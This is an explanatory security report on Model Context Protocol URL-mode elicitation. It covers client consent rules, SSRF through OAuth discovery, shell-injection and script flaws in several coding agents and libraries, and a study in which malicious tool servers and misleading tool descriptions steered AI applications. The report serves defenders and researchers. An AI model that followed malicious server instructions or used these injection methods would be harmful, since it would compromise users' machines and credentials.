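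The remedy is to identify the caller on every tool call and use only the tokens stored for that person, as MCP's sample procedure does. A server that requires no login of its own can't do this. If one of the 3,233 open servers that Zhou and colleagues found holds a token for somebody's account, anyone who can connect to it may be able to use that account through its tools.

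## What should a client do before it opens a server's link?

When a URL-mode request arrives, the client has three pieces of information: the connection it came from, the address the server wants opened, and the server's message. The client has to turn these into a question that the user can answer sensibly. Model Context Protocol sets seven rules for handling the address. Four are mandatory, and the other three are recommendations that a client can leave out and still comply with the standard.

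| Rule for the client | Status | Attack it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fetch the address or its metadata in advance | Mandatory | Silent requests that leak information or trigger actions |
| Do not open the address without explicit consent | Mandatory | Pages that open, or logins that finish, without the user's choice |
| Show the full address before asking | Mandatory | Shortened addresses that hide the destination |
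| Open it where neither the client nor the model can read the page | Mandatory | Capture of passwords and keys by the client |
| Highlight the domain | Recommended | Misleading subdomains |
| Warn about suspicious addresses | Recommended | Look-alike characters |
| Make no other link in a request clickable | Recommended | Links that bypass the consent prompt |

Clients also have general duties. They must make clear which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and clearly display the host the link leads to. So a client that doesn't highlight the domain within the address must still show it somewhere. The Agent Client Protocol has copied the seven rules, including which are mandatory and which are recommended.

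### Why the client must not look first

Many chat applications load a link as soon as it appears, so that they can show the page's title and a picture. If a client did this with a server's link, it would send a request before the user had read the prompt. That request could do several kinds of harm:

- It reveals an IP address and the exact time. A remote tool server already sees the address its tool calls come from, but if the AI application runs in the cloud, that is the cloud's address. A preview loaded by the user's own device would reveal the user's.
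- It can use up a one-time link, because the site counts the preview as the visit. If opening the link is itself the action, such as confirming an email address, the client has just performed it.
- It delivers any data in the address. Suppose a user runs a local tool server without internet access as a precaution. The server could write part of a private document into an address on an attacker's site, and the client's preview would carry it there.
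- It can reach systems that the attacker can't, such as a router's settings page or a company's internal database. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).

A preview could also mislead the user, since whoever runs the page chooses its title and picture.

To follow the rule, a client treats the address as plain text until the user agrees to open it, and turns off previews and site icons. The rule covers only the address and its metadata, so if the client displays the server's message as formatted text, an image embedded in the message could still trigger a request without the user noticing. Microsoft's code editor no longer displays remote images in its chat, according to VS Code's *Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, and a client could do the same in its prompts.

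### Request forgery during login discovery

The reported cases of request forgery in MCP occur when the client logs in to the tool server, not when it uses URL mode. Belt showed in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched the first login document from whatever address the server put in its 401 error.

In the test, Belt set up a client to contact a server on one port of the local machine. The server replied with a 401 error that named a different port, and the client automatically sent a request there, although the user had not approved anything and no tool had run. The Python SDK had a function to check that the document in the reply matched the tool server, but it ran only after the request had been sent. If the reply looked valid, the client then contacted the authorization server named in it, which could be a second internal machine.

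Belt's main example of a target is `169.254.169.254`, an address where a machine rented from a cloud provider can look up information about itself, sometimes including temporary credentials. The attacker doesn't normally see the reply, but credentials could end up in detailed logs, and error messages could reveal which internal services exist. Anthropic closed Belt's report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking.

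ToolHive, a program that runs tool servers in isolated containers, had a related flaw. Miggo's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that ToolHive required the document's address to use HTTPS but checked only the first address. A malicious server could give an HTTPS address on its own site and then redirect the request to an internal address. ToolHive followed the redirect from its main process, outside the containers meant to confine the server.

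In the reproduction, a stand-in for the cloud service returned credentials. On a real cloud machine, this would work only where AWS's older metadata service is still switched on. AWS's newer version and Google's equivalent require a special header that the redirected request lacks. A code scanner had flagged these requests as risky, but ToolHive's maintainers had suppressed the warnings, stating in comments that the addresses came from trusted sources.

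GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) lists the flaw under 15 July. Wiz's *CVE-2026-58196* lists version 0.31.0 as the fix and rates the severity 4.7 out of 10, although the advisory itself rated the flaw "High". The lower score seems fairer for most users because much depends on what the internal network contains.

A client can skip link previews, but it has to fetch login metadata to log in, so it must filter those metadata requests. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients require HTTPS, block private network addresses and apply both checks to every redirect. Operators of hosted clients should also consider sending the requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

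Belt prefers a simpler check, in which the client fetches the document only if its address has the same scheme, host and port as the tool server. This would stop the attack in the demonstration but not every variant, despite Belt's claim that it does. A malicious server could host the document itself and name an internal machine as its authorization server, or redirect the request as in the ToolHive case.

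Filtering addresses is also easy to get wrong. An attacker's domain can point to a public address when the client checks it and a private one when the client connects. The same address can also be written in several forms. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54450* (2026) describes how ToolHive's hand-written filter missed an IPv6 form of the cloud metadata address. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write their own filters. OSV's *CVE-2026-45609* reports that, with dynamic client registration on, the mcp-security library for the Spring AI framework fetched login addresses without checking whether they were internal until version 0.1.9.

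URL mode avoids these difficulties because the client never needs to read the page. A complete ban on prefetching costs it only the preview.

### Consent, and the name of whoever is asking

A client must not open the link until the user explicitly agrees. The client cannot rely on the service's consent page to ask the user, because a service that remembers an earlier approval may skip that page. If the client opened links automatically, it could then complete a login without the user clicking anything.

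Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes a prompt in which the agent displays the server, the reason for the request and the address, and the user can open the link, decline or cancel. The documentation for MCP's C# SDK on GitHub similarly tells developers to present the message and the address, ask for consent, and return `accept` only if the user agrees.

Each client's developer has to build this prompt. The Python SDK passes the address to a function that the developer writes. The sample function in the Model Context Protocol guide prints the link and immediately returns `accept`. It doesn't open the link, so the user can still ignore it, but the function reports consent that nobody gave. A developer who copied it and added a line to launch the browser would break the rule. The guide's text says to return the action the user chose.

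Some clients also let users turn off the consent prompt. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two such settings in OpenAI's command-line coding agent. One rejects every elicitation without showing it, which suits automated jobs. The other, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, approves them all. A user who starts the agent with that option has agreed not to be asked, but has not examined any particular link, so it is hard to call this explicit consent.

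In Anthropic's Claude, a tool server can embed a small app in the conversation. When the app tries to open a web page, Claude normally shows the address and asks the user to confirm. The developer of an app in Anthropic's directory can list destinations that open without confirmation, but the exception applies only when the user has just clicked something in the app. MCP's rule for URL mode, which covers a different kind of link, makes no exception for trusted destinations.

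The prompt must also identify the server making the request. Otherwise a malicious server could write a message that seems to come from the AI application or from another connected server. It is safest for the client to take the server's name from its own record of the connection and display it outside the area that the server's text can fill. For a remote server, the client can also show the web address.

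Clients have omitted this kind of label where the standard left it optional. In sampling, an MCP feature, a server asks the client's language model to write something. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue gave users no visible sign that a sampling message came from a server. The test did not cover elicitation, where the label is mandatory.

A client should make the option to refuse prominent, because if only the "Continue" button stands out, refusing looks like it will break the task. The client also needs its own limit on how often one server may ask, because a server can return the same request on every retry. Shen and colleagues recommend limiting the frequency of approval requests and alerting users when it is unusually high.

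### Reading three addresses

The client must show the whole address because an attacker can put the revealing part in whatever part the client cuts off. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dialog that shows the harmless start of a file name and cuts off the command that follows. A client can wrap a long address over several lines instead of replacing part of it with dots.

Showing everything creates a problem of its own. A link to an OAuth login can run to several hundred characters, most of them meaningless to the user, and the domain is easy to miss among them. Highlighting the domain is meant to solve this. Suppose a user has connected a tool server at `mcp.example.com`, and the prompt shows one of these addresses:

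| Address in the prompt | Domain to check | Who controls the page |
|---|---|---|
| `https://mcp.example.com/connect?id=7f3a` | `example.com` | The tool server's operator |
| `https://mcp.example.com.attacker.net/connect?id=7f3a` | `attacker.net` | The attacker |
| `https://mcp.exаmple.com/connect?id=7f3a` | `xn--exmple-4nf.com` | Whoever registered the look-alike name |

The host name is the part between `https://` and the next slash, and its right-hand end identifies the owner. Whoever owns `example.com` can create `mcp.example.com` or any other name ending in `.example.com`. In the legitimate address, the host name is followed by a page called `connect` and an identifier for this request.

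The deceptive subdomain `mcp.example.com.attacker.net` belongs to the owner of `attacker.net`, who has put `mcp.example.com` in front. People read from left to right, so they see the familiar name first, and on a narrow screen they may not look further. The trick is much easier to see if the client highlights `attacker.net`. A program that compares host names exactly will not match this address to a trusted one. Anthropic's documentation lists an address of this kind as not matching a trusted `example.com`.

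The third address looks identical to the first in most fonts, but the "a" in "example" is a Cyrillic letter. Highlighting the domain doesn't help, because the domain looks right. The internet's naming system stores such names in Punycode, which encodes other alphabets in English letters, digits and hyphens. Each encoded part starts with `xn--`. A client can convert the host name to this form, show the result and warn the user.

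Finding a link's domain takes care. The domain can be longer than the last two parts of the host name, as in `example.co.uk`, and some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain of a shared domain. Browser makers use a public list of these cases, and a client can use it too. In `https://example.com@attacker.net/`, `example.com` is a user name and the browser goes to `attacker.net`, so the client should parse the address as the browser does. VS Code 1.100.0 and earlier had a similar flaw, in which a crafted address could pass as trusted because of how the editor matched wildcards in its list of trusted domains.

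Punycode warnings would also appear every time for legitimate domains, such as a German company's name with an umlaut or a Chinese company's name in Chinese characters. A client could warn only about names that mix alphabets, but an attacker can sometimes spell a whole name in Cyrillic letters that look Latin. Neither test catches `examp1e.com`, with a digit in place of a letter, or a plausible new name such as `example-login.com`. An attacker who runs the tool server under their own domain doesn't need to imitate another one.

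Developers may also skip the recommended rules. In February 2026 a contributor proposed adding URL mode to MCP Inspector, the project's tool for testing servers, and checked the work against the specification. According to iturgeon's *feat: Support for URL mode elicitation* (2026), the code showed the full address, asked for consent, highlighted the domain and accepted only HTTPS, but it had no Punycode warning and no limit on repeated requests. A maintainer closed the proposal because another version was already under way, so it is weak evidence of what users eventually received.

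### A browser that the client cannot read

After the user agrees, the client must open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from seeing the page's contents or what the user types. Otherwise, URL mode would have no advantage over a form.

Model Context Protocol illustrates the rule with two Apple components for iPhone apps, allowing SFSafariViewController but not WKWebView. Both display web pages inside the app, and a user might not notice the difference.

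An app that opens a web page in WKWebView has control over that page. It can run its own code in the page, read the text, record what the user types and copy the cookies that keep the user logged in. It can also leave out the address bar or draw a false one. Even an AI application built in good faith could leak a password by accident, for instance through a feature that lets the model read the current page.

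SFSafariViewController shows the page in Safari's own interface inside the app. It displays the site's address, and the app can't read the page, the cookies or what the user types. It keeps its cookies separate from the main Safari app's, so a user who is already logged in to a service in Safari may have to log in again, including on a connect page that uses a cookie to check who has opened it.

A desktop client can open the link in the user's normal browser, as long as it doesn't pass the address through a command shell that could execute part of it. A client that runs in a browser can open the link in a new tab. The proposed code for MCP Inspector did this with the options `noopener`, which prevents the new page from controlling the page that opened it, and `noreferrer`, which withholds the address of the page the user came from.

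These measures work only if the client has no other view of the browser. An agent that can take screenshots or operate the user's browser could still read a login page that opens in an ordinary tab. To follow the rule, a client with such an agent must suspend those abilities while the user logs in, or open the page somewhere the agent can't reach.

The rule also protects the user only from the client. In *Building MCP Together*, Barbettini's company, Arcade, sets out the assumptions behind URL mode, labelling the client "untrusted" and the tool server "trusted". These labels make sense for a company whose own server handles the tokens, and they explain why the strictest browser rule concerns what the client can see.

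### Links outside the link field

A server could avoid the consent prompt by putting its link in the message, with text such as "If the button doesn't work, log in here". If the client made that text clickable, a single click would open an address the client had never checked or displayed in full. In formatted text, the visible words could show a different address from the one that opens.

Clients should make a link clickable only when it is in the `url` field of a URL-mode request. The simplest way is to show everything else from the server, including form labels and default values, as plain text and to turn off any feature that converts addresses into links. Servers are also advised not to put clickable links in forms.

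Showing the message as plain text doesn't stop a user from copying an address from it into a browser. A client could reduce that risk by telling the user when the message contains an address other than the one it is asking permission to open.

### The address is only where the browser starts

A user who reads the address correctly still learns only which page loads first, and that page can immediately redirect the browser elsewhere. Redirects are a normal part of the design. In the sequence that Barbettini presents, the user opens the server's link and the browser then moves on to the outside service. A client therefore can't treat every redirect as an attack. Because it must not fetch the page, it also can't find out where a redirect leads before it asks the user whether to open the link.

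The ban on prefetching stops the client from following redirects to show the user the final address, but this takes away less protection than it seems to, because that address would be unreliable. A malicious server could send the client's test request to the real Google login page and send the user's browser to a copy a few seconds later. Relaxing the ban would also bring back the silent requests.

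A link to a trusted domain can still be unsafe. Some legitimate sites have an open redirect, which is a page that forwards visitors to any address given in the link. An attacker can use such a page to show a well-known domain in the prompt and still send the user to a fake login page.

The user can first see the real destination in the browser's address bar. This is another reason to prefer SFSafariViewController, which displays the address, to a component that relies on the app to display it. A client's prompt could also include a warning that the page may lead to another site and a reminder to check the address again before typing a password.

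### The provider missing from the prompt

The connect page adds a second difficulty, because it puts the server's own address in the prompt. Compare the two links that a server might send for the same GitHub login:

| | Link straight to GitHub | Link to the server's connect page |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the prompt | `github.com` | `example.com` |
| Permissions visible in the address | Often, as in `scope=repo` | No |
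| Who will receive the token | Only a code such as `client_id=abc123` | The tool server, by its domain |
| Can the server check who opened the link before GitHub loads? | No | Yes |

With the direct link, the highlighted domain would be `github.com` whether the tool was honest or malicious, and the user might take that as a sign of safety. The connect page names the party that will hold the token, which is arguably more important. It omits the service and the permissions, which the user needs to judge whether the request fits the task.

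Arcade's guide sketches a request with optional fields for the OAuth provider and the required scopes. These fields would have let a client show a message like "This server says it will ask GitHub for access to your repositories", but the final specification doesn't include them.

A malicious server could put anything in those fields, and the client couldn't check them against GitHub's consent page because it isn't allowed to read that page. The fields would still be useful, because a user who had just read "calendar only" would be more likely to notice mail access listed on the consent page, and the client would have a record of the false statement.

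Without any new fields, a client can compare a link's domain with the address it uses to reach the server. If the server links to its own connect page, the two should normally match, and the client could point out a mismatch. This check would be useful but weak, because payment pages often belong to another company and a local server may have no web address to compare.

### What servers must keep out of the address

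Model Context Protocol also forbids servers from putting credentials or personal details about the user in the link's address. An address such as `/connect?email=joe@example.com` would expose Joe's email to anyone who could see the screen, the client's logs or the browser's history. The server should instead use an identifier that means nothing to anybody else and keep the details on its own machines.

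The server must also not send a pre-authenticated link, which gives access to a protected page without a login, like the links websites often email to people who have forgotten their password. In URL mode, the client sees the link before the user does, so a malicious client could open it first and act as the user. The sample payment link in the Python SDK guide ends in a booking ID, which is safe as long as the ID doesn't let whoever opens the link see or change the booking.

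Outside development environments, servers should use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and prevents others on the network from reading or changing the page. HTTPS doesn't show that the site is trustworthy, since an attacker can get a certificate for their own domain.

A client can enforce only some of these rules. It can refuse a link that starts with `http://`, and it may recognise an email address in the link. But a string that logs in whoever opens the link can look exactly like a harmless identifier, so the client has to rely on the server to leave such strings out.

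Barbettini and Dawson's original proposal was stricter than the final text in several ways:

- It allowed only HTTPS links, whereas the specification recommends HTTPS for servers and doesn't tell clients to reject anything else in URL mode.
- It required clients to check links for request forgery. The URL-mode rules have no such requirement.
- It required servers to limit how often they send requests, and to check the user's identity twice.

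The final text is stricter than the proposal on other points. The proposal told clients to display the domain, but its requirements didn't mention the full address or prefetching. The final text's ban on prefetching removes most of the need for a forgery check, because a client that never fetches the link can't be tricked into sending a request to an internal machine.

The check would still be useful when the user agrees to open the link. The browser runs inside the user's home or office network, so a link to `http://192.168.1.1/` could open their router's settings page. A tool server on the user's own computer may have a good reason to open a page there, so a client shouldn't block every local address. It could accept HTTPS links, make an exception for a local server the user has installed, and refuse other private addresses.

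## Where have clients failed to handle these requests safely?

Even when a client shows the user a clear prompt, opening the server's link can give the server control of the user's computer. Researchers found this fault in several popular AI applications in 2025. The tool server supplied a login address, and each client passed it to a browser window or a system command without making sure it was safe to open.

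These flaws were all in the client's own login to the tool server, where the URL-mode rules of the Model Context Protocol don't apply. But a client may well use the same code to open login links and URL-mode links, in which case a flaw in that code would affect URL mode too.

### How a login address can run code

A web address begins with a scheme, such as `https`, which determines how software handles the rest. A `file` address can open a program on the user's computer, and a `javascript` address contains code that the browser runs in the current page. If an AI application that runs in a browser opens whatever address a server supplies, it may run the server's code with access to everything on the application's page.

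A client that runs in a terminal has to ask the operating system to open a browser. Some clients do this by inserting the address into a line of text and passing that line to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning in the shell, such as separating one command from the next. If the address contains them, the shell may run part of it as a command, and this can happen even with an ordinary web address.

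The attacker only needs the user to connect to a malicious server and reach the point where the login page opens, without typing a password or approving any permissions. The attacker may also gain far more than a token, because a program running under the user's account can often read the files and saved credentials of many other services.

### Veria Labs' tests

The security firm Veria Labs first found the problem in June 2025, in Cloudflare's `use-mcp` (*From MCP to Shell*, 2025). Developers use this library to connect web applications to tool servers, and they were downloading it more than 36,000 times a week. The library opened the server's address in a new window. If the address contained a script, the browser treated the new window as part of the same site, so the script could change the original page. The researchers demonstrated this on Cloudflare's AI playground, where an attacker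 could have used it to take over a user's session.

MCP Inspector, the project's testing tool, had the same flaw with worse consequences (CVE-2025-58444). Inspector consists of a browser page and a helper program on the developer's computer that starts local tool servers on request. The helper accepts only requests that include a secret token, but the token was in the page's address. A malicious script could read the token there and use it to make the helper start any program on the computer.

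Version 1.0.53 of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected any address that did not begin with `http://` or `https://`. On Windows, it passed accepted addresses to the `cmd.exe` shell, and the researchers were able to add a second command to an otherwise normal address. Version 1.0.54 switched to PowerShell, a newer Windows shell, and put the address in double quotes. PowerShell evaluates expressions inside double quotes, so a modified attack still worked.

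The same modified attack worked on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which launched the browser with a popular package called `open`. On Windows, `open` also used PowerShell. The package's documentation warns developers to clean up untrusted input themselves.

The attack failed on ChatGPT, although ChatGPT also passed the server's address straight to a new window. Its content security policy, a set of restrictions on what code the browser may run on a page, blocked the script. The researchers then tried an address that contained a whole web page, and the policy blocked that too. Claude's web application sent the browser to the malicious address through a redirect from Anthropic's servers, and browsers don't run scripts from such redirects. Neither product stopped the malicious address itself, so both depended on another layer of protection to block the attack.

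### mcp-remote

*Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), which the security company JFrog published two months before Veria Labs' report, describes a similar flaw. The mcp-remote program connects AI applications to remote tool servers when the applications support only local ones, as Claude Desktop originally did. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Version 0.1.16 fixed it.

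The attack only required a user to add a malicious server to their application's settings and restart the application. `mcp-remote` then contacted the server, which requested a login and supplied the login page's address. Like Gemini CLI, `mcp-remote` passed that address to the `open` package.

JFrog first tried a `file` address, which started a program already on the computer but couldn't give it any instructions. An ordinary web address could carry a command, but `mcp-remote` altered the spaces in it, and most useful commands need spaces. The researchers got around this by using an address with a made-up scheme. The code that processes addresses left the rest of the text unchanged, and PowerShell ran the command in it, so the researchers could run any command they chose on Windows. On macOS and Linux, `open` does not use a shell, so they could start programs but had little control over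 what they did.

The `open` package encoded its whole command before sending it to PowerShell, but the encoding offered no protection because PowerShell decodes the command before running it.

Even without running the tool server, an attacker on the same network can replace its reply with their own if the client connects over unencrypted HTTP. JFrog considered this likely inside local networks, where people are more willing to trust a server and connect without encryption.

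`mcp-remote` also printed the full login address with a request to visit it, but then opened the address immediately, so a user who noticed something odd had no chance to refuse.

### Comparing the fixes

The companies fixed the fault in different ways:

| Fix | Where | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the scheme | Cloudflare's `use-mcp` | Scripts posing as addresses | Shell commands inside an ordinary web address |
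| Escape special characters | Gemini CLI | Shell commands | Any special character the developer forgot |
| Open the link without a shell | Claude Code | Shell commands | Script and `file` addresses, unless the client also checks the scheme |
| Block dangerous schemes in shared code | MCP's TypeScript SDK | Known dangerous schemes, in every client that updates | Schemes that are not on the list |

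Claude Code's final version has the strongest combination of defences, as it still accepts only `http` and `https` addresses and passes them directly to the part of Windows that opens links. Google stopped using the `open` package but kept PowerShell, and made single quotes in the address harmless. Veria Labs judged Google's fix effective but not very robust.

Veria Labs considered Anthropic's change to the TypeScript SDK the most important fix, because MCP Inspector and many other tools use that SDK. It was the quickest way to protect many clients at once. But the change relies on a list of forbidden schemes, which is weaker than a list of permitted ones because no one would think to forbid a made-up scheme like the one in JFrog's attack.

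Qwen Code, a coding agent based on Gemini CLI, inherited Gemini CLI's flaw, and its developers had to copy the fix. Another application, Cherry Studio, had a similar flaw, but the researchers couldn't find a suitable security contact there. Cherry Studio later adopted the checking package that Cloudflare had written.

Cloudflare released its fix 11 days after the report. The Inspector flaw took longer to go from report to public advisory, from 23 June to 6 September. Claude Code and Gemini CLI could distribute their fixes quickly because both have automatic updaters.

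### OpenCode and the page after the login

In 2026, researchers found a flaw in the coding tool OpenCode that none of these fixes would have prevented. The login address was harmless, and the attack came in the authorization server's reply.

When a user logs in to a remote tool server, OpenCode runs a small web server on the user's computer to receive the reply. If the login fails, this local server shows a page with the error description it received. OpenCode put the description into the page without making any code in it harmless. A malicious tool server could therefore use its login page to redirect the browser immediately to the local server with a script in the error description, and the browser would run the script.

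Such a script could do only limited damage on most websites, but OpenCode accepted commands from any page hosted on the user's own computer, including the error page. The script could start a session and run shell commands without going through the AI model. The user saw only a page saying that authorization had failed.

OpenCode had no password by default. Setting one would have blocked the commands, although the script would still have run. The flaw was still open on 19 March 2026.

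MCP's July 2026 revision forbids clients from showing error text if the reply names the wrong issuer. That rule would not have prevented this attack, because the attacker's authorization server could correctly name itself as the issuer. OpenCode needed to display the error as plain text and refuse commands from pages it had not authenticated.

### Would the URL-mode rules have helped?

In most cases, applying the URL-mode rules to these clients' own logins would have made little difference. Users would have seen the full address and had to agree before anything opened, but they were expecting to log in, and clicking "Open" would have triggered the attack.

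Seeing the full address would not have warned users much either. In the attack on Claude Code, the address began normally but contained a command further along. A careful programmer might have noticed it, but real OAuth links also contain long strings of symbols. In the OpenCode attack, the script was not in the address at all.

| Product | Would consent and the full address have stopped the attack? | What would have stopped it? |
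|---|---|---|
| `use-mcp` and MCP Inspector | Only if the user recognised a script | Accepting only `http` and `https` |
| Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Probably not | Opening the link without a shell |
| `mcp-remote` | Only if the user found the address suspicious | Accepting only `http` and `https`, and opening the link without a shell |
| OpenCode | No | Showing the error as plain text |

Two of the recommended rules might have helped indirectly. A client that highlights the domain could refuse to open a script address, because it has no domain to highlight. A client that warns about suspicious addresses could also flag unusual schemes, although MCP's rule is aimed at look-alike characters. Barbettini and Dawson's original proposal allowed only HTTPS links, which would have stopped script and `file` addresses but not shell commands inside a valid HTTPS address.

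The seven rules concern what the user sees and what the client can read afterwards, but not how the client should pass an address to the operating system. A developer could therefore follow all seven and still make the mistake that Anthropic made twice in Claude Code.

### How applications handled malicious servers in 2025

*When MCP Servers Attack* is a useful baseline because it tested a much wider range of attacks. It divides them into twelve categories by the part of the server that the attacker uses, such as its name, its start-up code or the output of its tools. One category includes login addresses that lead to a malicious site or contain commands, so the researchers recognised the fault that Veria Labs exploited.

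Researchers built a test server for each category of attack and tried it on Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a simple application based on the fast-agent framework, which ran five models between them. Six of the twelve attacks succeeded in every trial. Of the other attacks they measured, malicious prompt templates had the lowest average success rate, at 46.7%.

These figures are limited evidence about requests for credentials, because the study gives no separate success rates for elicitation abuse or phishing. It puts elicitation abuse in the category for hidden behaviour in a tool's code, which had a success rate of 100%, but it attributes that result to applications running extra malicious code without noticing. Phishing is one of five kinds of attack in the category for malicious tool output.

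In a third test, a malicious prompt template asked for sensitive information that it didn't need, and Claude Desktop displayed the form. The study gives no success rate because the result depends on whether the user fills in the form.

The client's design sometimes made a large difference to whether attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o, attacks using misleading tool descriptions succeeded every time in the fast-agent application and never in Cursor. When the researchers copied Cursor's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) into fast-agent, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. But in Cursor the same attack succeeded in at least 93% of trials on the other three models tested, so a system prompt that helps one model may do almost nothing for another.

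The researchers also tested whether security scanners could find malicious servers before anyone installed them. They wrote a program that assembled servers from ready-made parts and used it to produce 120 malicious ones, ten for each category. With only ten tools and ten resources, such a program could produce more than a million different servers.

One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120, all with misleading tool descriptions. It has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. The other, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the server's files. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten with malicious tool output. Each scan cost about 50 cents and took around ten minutes. A directory could afford to check new servers this way, but the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour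 after the check.

Later work suggests that protection is still inconsistent. *MCP-DPT* (2026), an analysis of MCP defences, concludes that researchers usually propose defences in isolation and that developers apply them unevenly. It did not repeat the 2025 attacks on newer models, so it does not show how much the success rates have changed.

### How closely do developers follow the standard?

Many developers build clients with an official SDK, so if the SDK ignores a rule, every client built with it may do the same. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, checked ten official SDKs against the 275 rules in a mid-2025 revision of MCP. They used conventional code analysis to find the parts of each SDK relevant to each rule, and a language model to judge whether those parts followed it.

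The analysis found 1,270 cases in which an SDK did not implement a rule. The Go SDK had the fewest (80) and the PHP SDK had the most (211). Only 59 of the 275 rules were mandatory in all circumstances. Yang and colleagues argue that this flexibility causes most of the gaps, because developers follow the core requirements but leave out optional ones.

Their own counts only weakly support that explanation. Across ten SDKs, the 59 mandatory rules give 590 chances to fail, and the analysis found 275 failures (47%). The other 216 rules give 2,160 chances, and the per-SDK figures add up to 995 failures (46%). Developers seem to have missed mandatory rules about as often as the rest. Changing "should" to "must" in the standard may therefore achieve less than supporters of the change hope, unless somebody also tests the software.

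The method also produces false positives. Experts checked 20 reported gaps in each SDK and found that 86% were real on average, but only 13 of the 20 were real in the Python SDK. The researchers then had a language model decide which gaps an attacker could exploit. It chose 1,265 of the 1,270, so this step does little to identify the dangerous ones.

Their main example has a similar weakness. The Python SDK did not automatically notify clients when a server changed its tools, so a malicious server could change them silently. But an attacker who controls the server could leave out the notification whatever the SDK did. MCP's security team agreed only that it is good practice for servers to declare such changes.

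Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. The maintainers also invited them to contribute their tool to a planned set of MCP conformance tests. Such tests would be particularly useful for URL mode, which did not exist in the revision the study examined.

The most detailed public check of URL mode is the checklist that iturgeon wrote for the proposed version of MCP Inspector. It lists 14 requirements as met and three features as missing. One of the 14, that the prompt clearly identifies the server, looks doubtful. The checklist marks it as met because the prompt shows the server's message, the link's domain, the full address and the request's identifier. The server chose all four, so none is the client's own record of which server sent the request.

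The discussion also revealed a problem in the SDK that Inspector is built on. When a server rejected a tool call and listed the links to visit first, the SDK turned the error into text that the client could not read reliably, and so lost the links. A maintainer was holding back another version of the feature while the team worked on this problem. Testing was also difficult because few servers supported URL mode in February 2026, so the contributor had to use a private one.

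### How current clients answer

Support for URL mode is still much less common than support for forms. Vercel tells developers that nearly every client with elicitation can show forms, while URL mode is optional. It also warns that code written for the November 2025 version of URL mode needs a rewrite, because the July 2026 revision removed several of its parts. For now, many servers that need an API key will connect to clients that can only show forms, which MCP forbids servers to use for this purpose.

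Anthropic's Claude Code supports both form and URL modes, but not on every connection. According to Anthropic's documentation, it accepts URL-mode requests on any connection that uses the July 2026 revision. With older revisions, it accepts them from servers in the user's own configuration, but connectors that the user added on Anthropic's website can only send forms. The documentation also gives a username and password prompt as an example of a form, so a developer who follows it would break the standard.

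When a server sends a link, Claude Code asks the user whether to open it in the browser. It then passes the address to the operating system as a command-line argument. This step went wrong in 2025, and Claude Code now limits the argument's length, which allows about 8,000 characters for a plain address and roughly 4,000 for one full of special characters. If an address is too long, the user can only decline.

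Users and organisations can also write small scripts, called hooks, that answer requests before anybody sees them. Anthropic's example hook declines every link and leaves forms to the user. A hook could also check the link's domain against a list of approved sites. If a hook accepts a link, the server receives `accept` but the page never opens. This is safe for the user, but it falsely signals to the server that someone agreed.

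A second kind of hook runs after the user answers a form and before the answer goes to the server. An organisation could use it to search answers for API keys. *When MCP Servers Attack* similarly recommends that applications check outgoing messages for sensitive data. However, the hook also runs when the user refuses, and a badly written one can turn the refusal into an acceptance.

From version 2.1.105 until version 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored one of the ways a hook could block a request or an answer. An organisation that relied on this method would have thought it was stopping keys from leaving when it wasn't. Other ways of blocking still worked.

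OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a simpler control, the `mcp_elicitations` setting, which can reject every elicitation (OpenAI, *Configuration Reference*). Rejecting everything blocks malicious requests in both modes, but it also blocks legitimate ones.

Codex can also let a second AI agent review some approval prompts in place of the user, who is the default reviewer. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI*, says this agent, called Guardian, assesses each elicitation first and can decline it before the user sees anything. OpenAI's description of the setting mentions only "eligible approval prompts", so it is unclear whether these include elicitations. If they do, Guardian could catch a form that plainly asks for a password, and an attacker would have to mislead both Guardian and the user.

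GitHub's Copilot CLI gives organisations less control. It can run a script when an elicitation dialog appears, but GitHub describes this as a notification that never blocks the session. A security team could use the script to record that a server had made a request, but not to stop it.

The most cautious client is OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run Codex inside it. According to OpenClaw's *Codex native permissions and elicitations*, the client shows the link as plain text with options to continue or decline, and never fetches or opens it. Users have to open the address in a browser themselves, which is less convenient but removes the browser-launching step that caused the flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and `mcp-remote`.

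OpenClaw also checks the address before showing it. It rejects any link that:

- is longer than 2,048 characters
- uses a scheme other than `http` or `https`
- contains a user name or password, which also blocks the trick of putting a trusted domain before an `@` sign
- contains control characters or invisible characters

When OpenClaw rejects a link, it shows the user an explanation. Its link checks are easy to build and would have stopped the script and `file` addresses from 2025. But they allow unencrypted `http` links, and an attacker's ordinary web address would pass all of them.

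OpenClaw is less strict about forms. If a server marks a field as secret, OpenClaw warns the user, asks for the value separately and does not keep a lasting record of the question. It does not use field names to detect secrets, so a server can request a password in an unmarked field and OpenClaw will treat it like any other question.

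## Do users notice a malicious request?

The rules on consent and on displaying the address protect users only if they read the prompt, understand it and are willing to refuse. No published study appears to have tested whether users do this with URL-mode prompts. The closest evidence concerns how people read addresses in a browser and how they answer AI agents' permission prompts.

### Reading an address

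In November 2018, researchers at Google showed 1,180 people in the United States a picture of a normal-looking Google login page with the address `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com`, which belongs to whoever controls `tinyurl.com`. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton et al., 2019) reports that 85% of participants identified the site as Google and only 13% identified it correctly from the address. One participant felt very comfortable logging in "because the URL looks like a Google page should".

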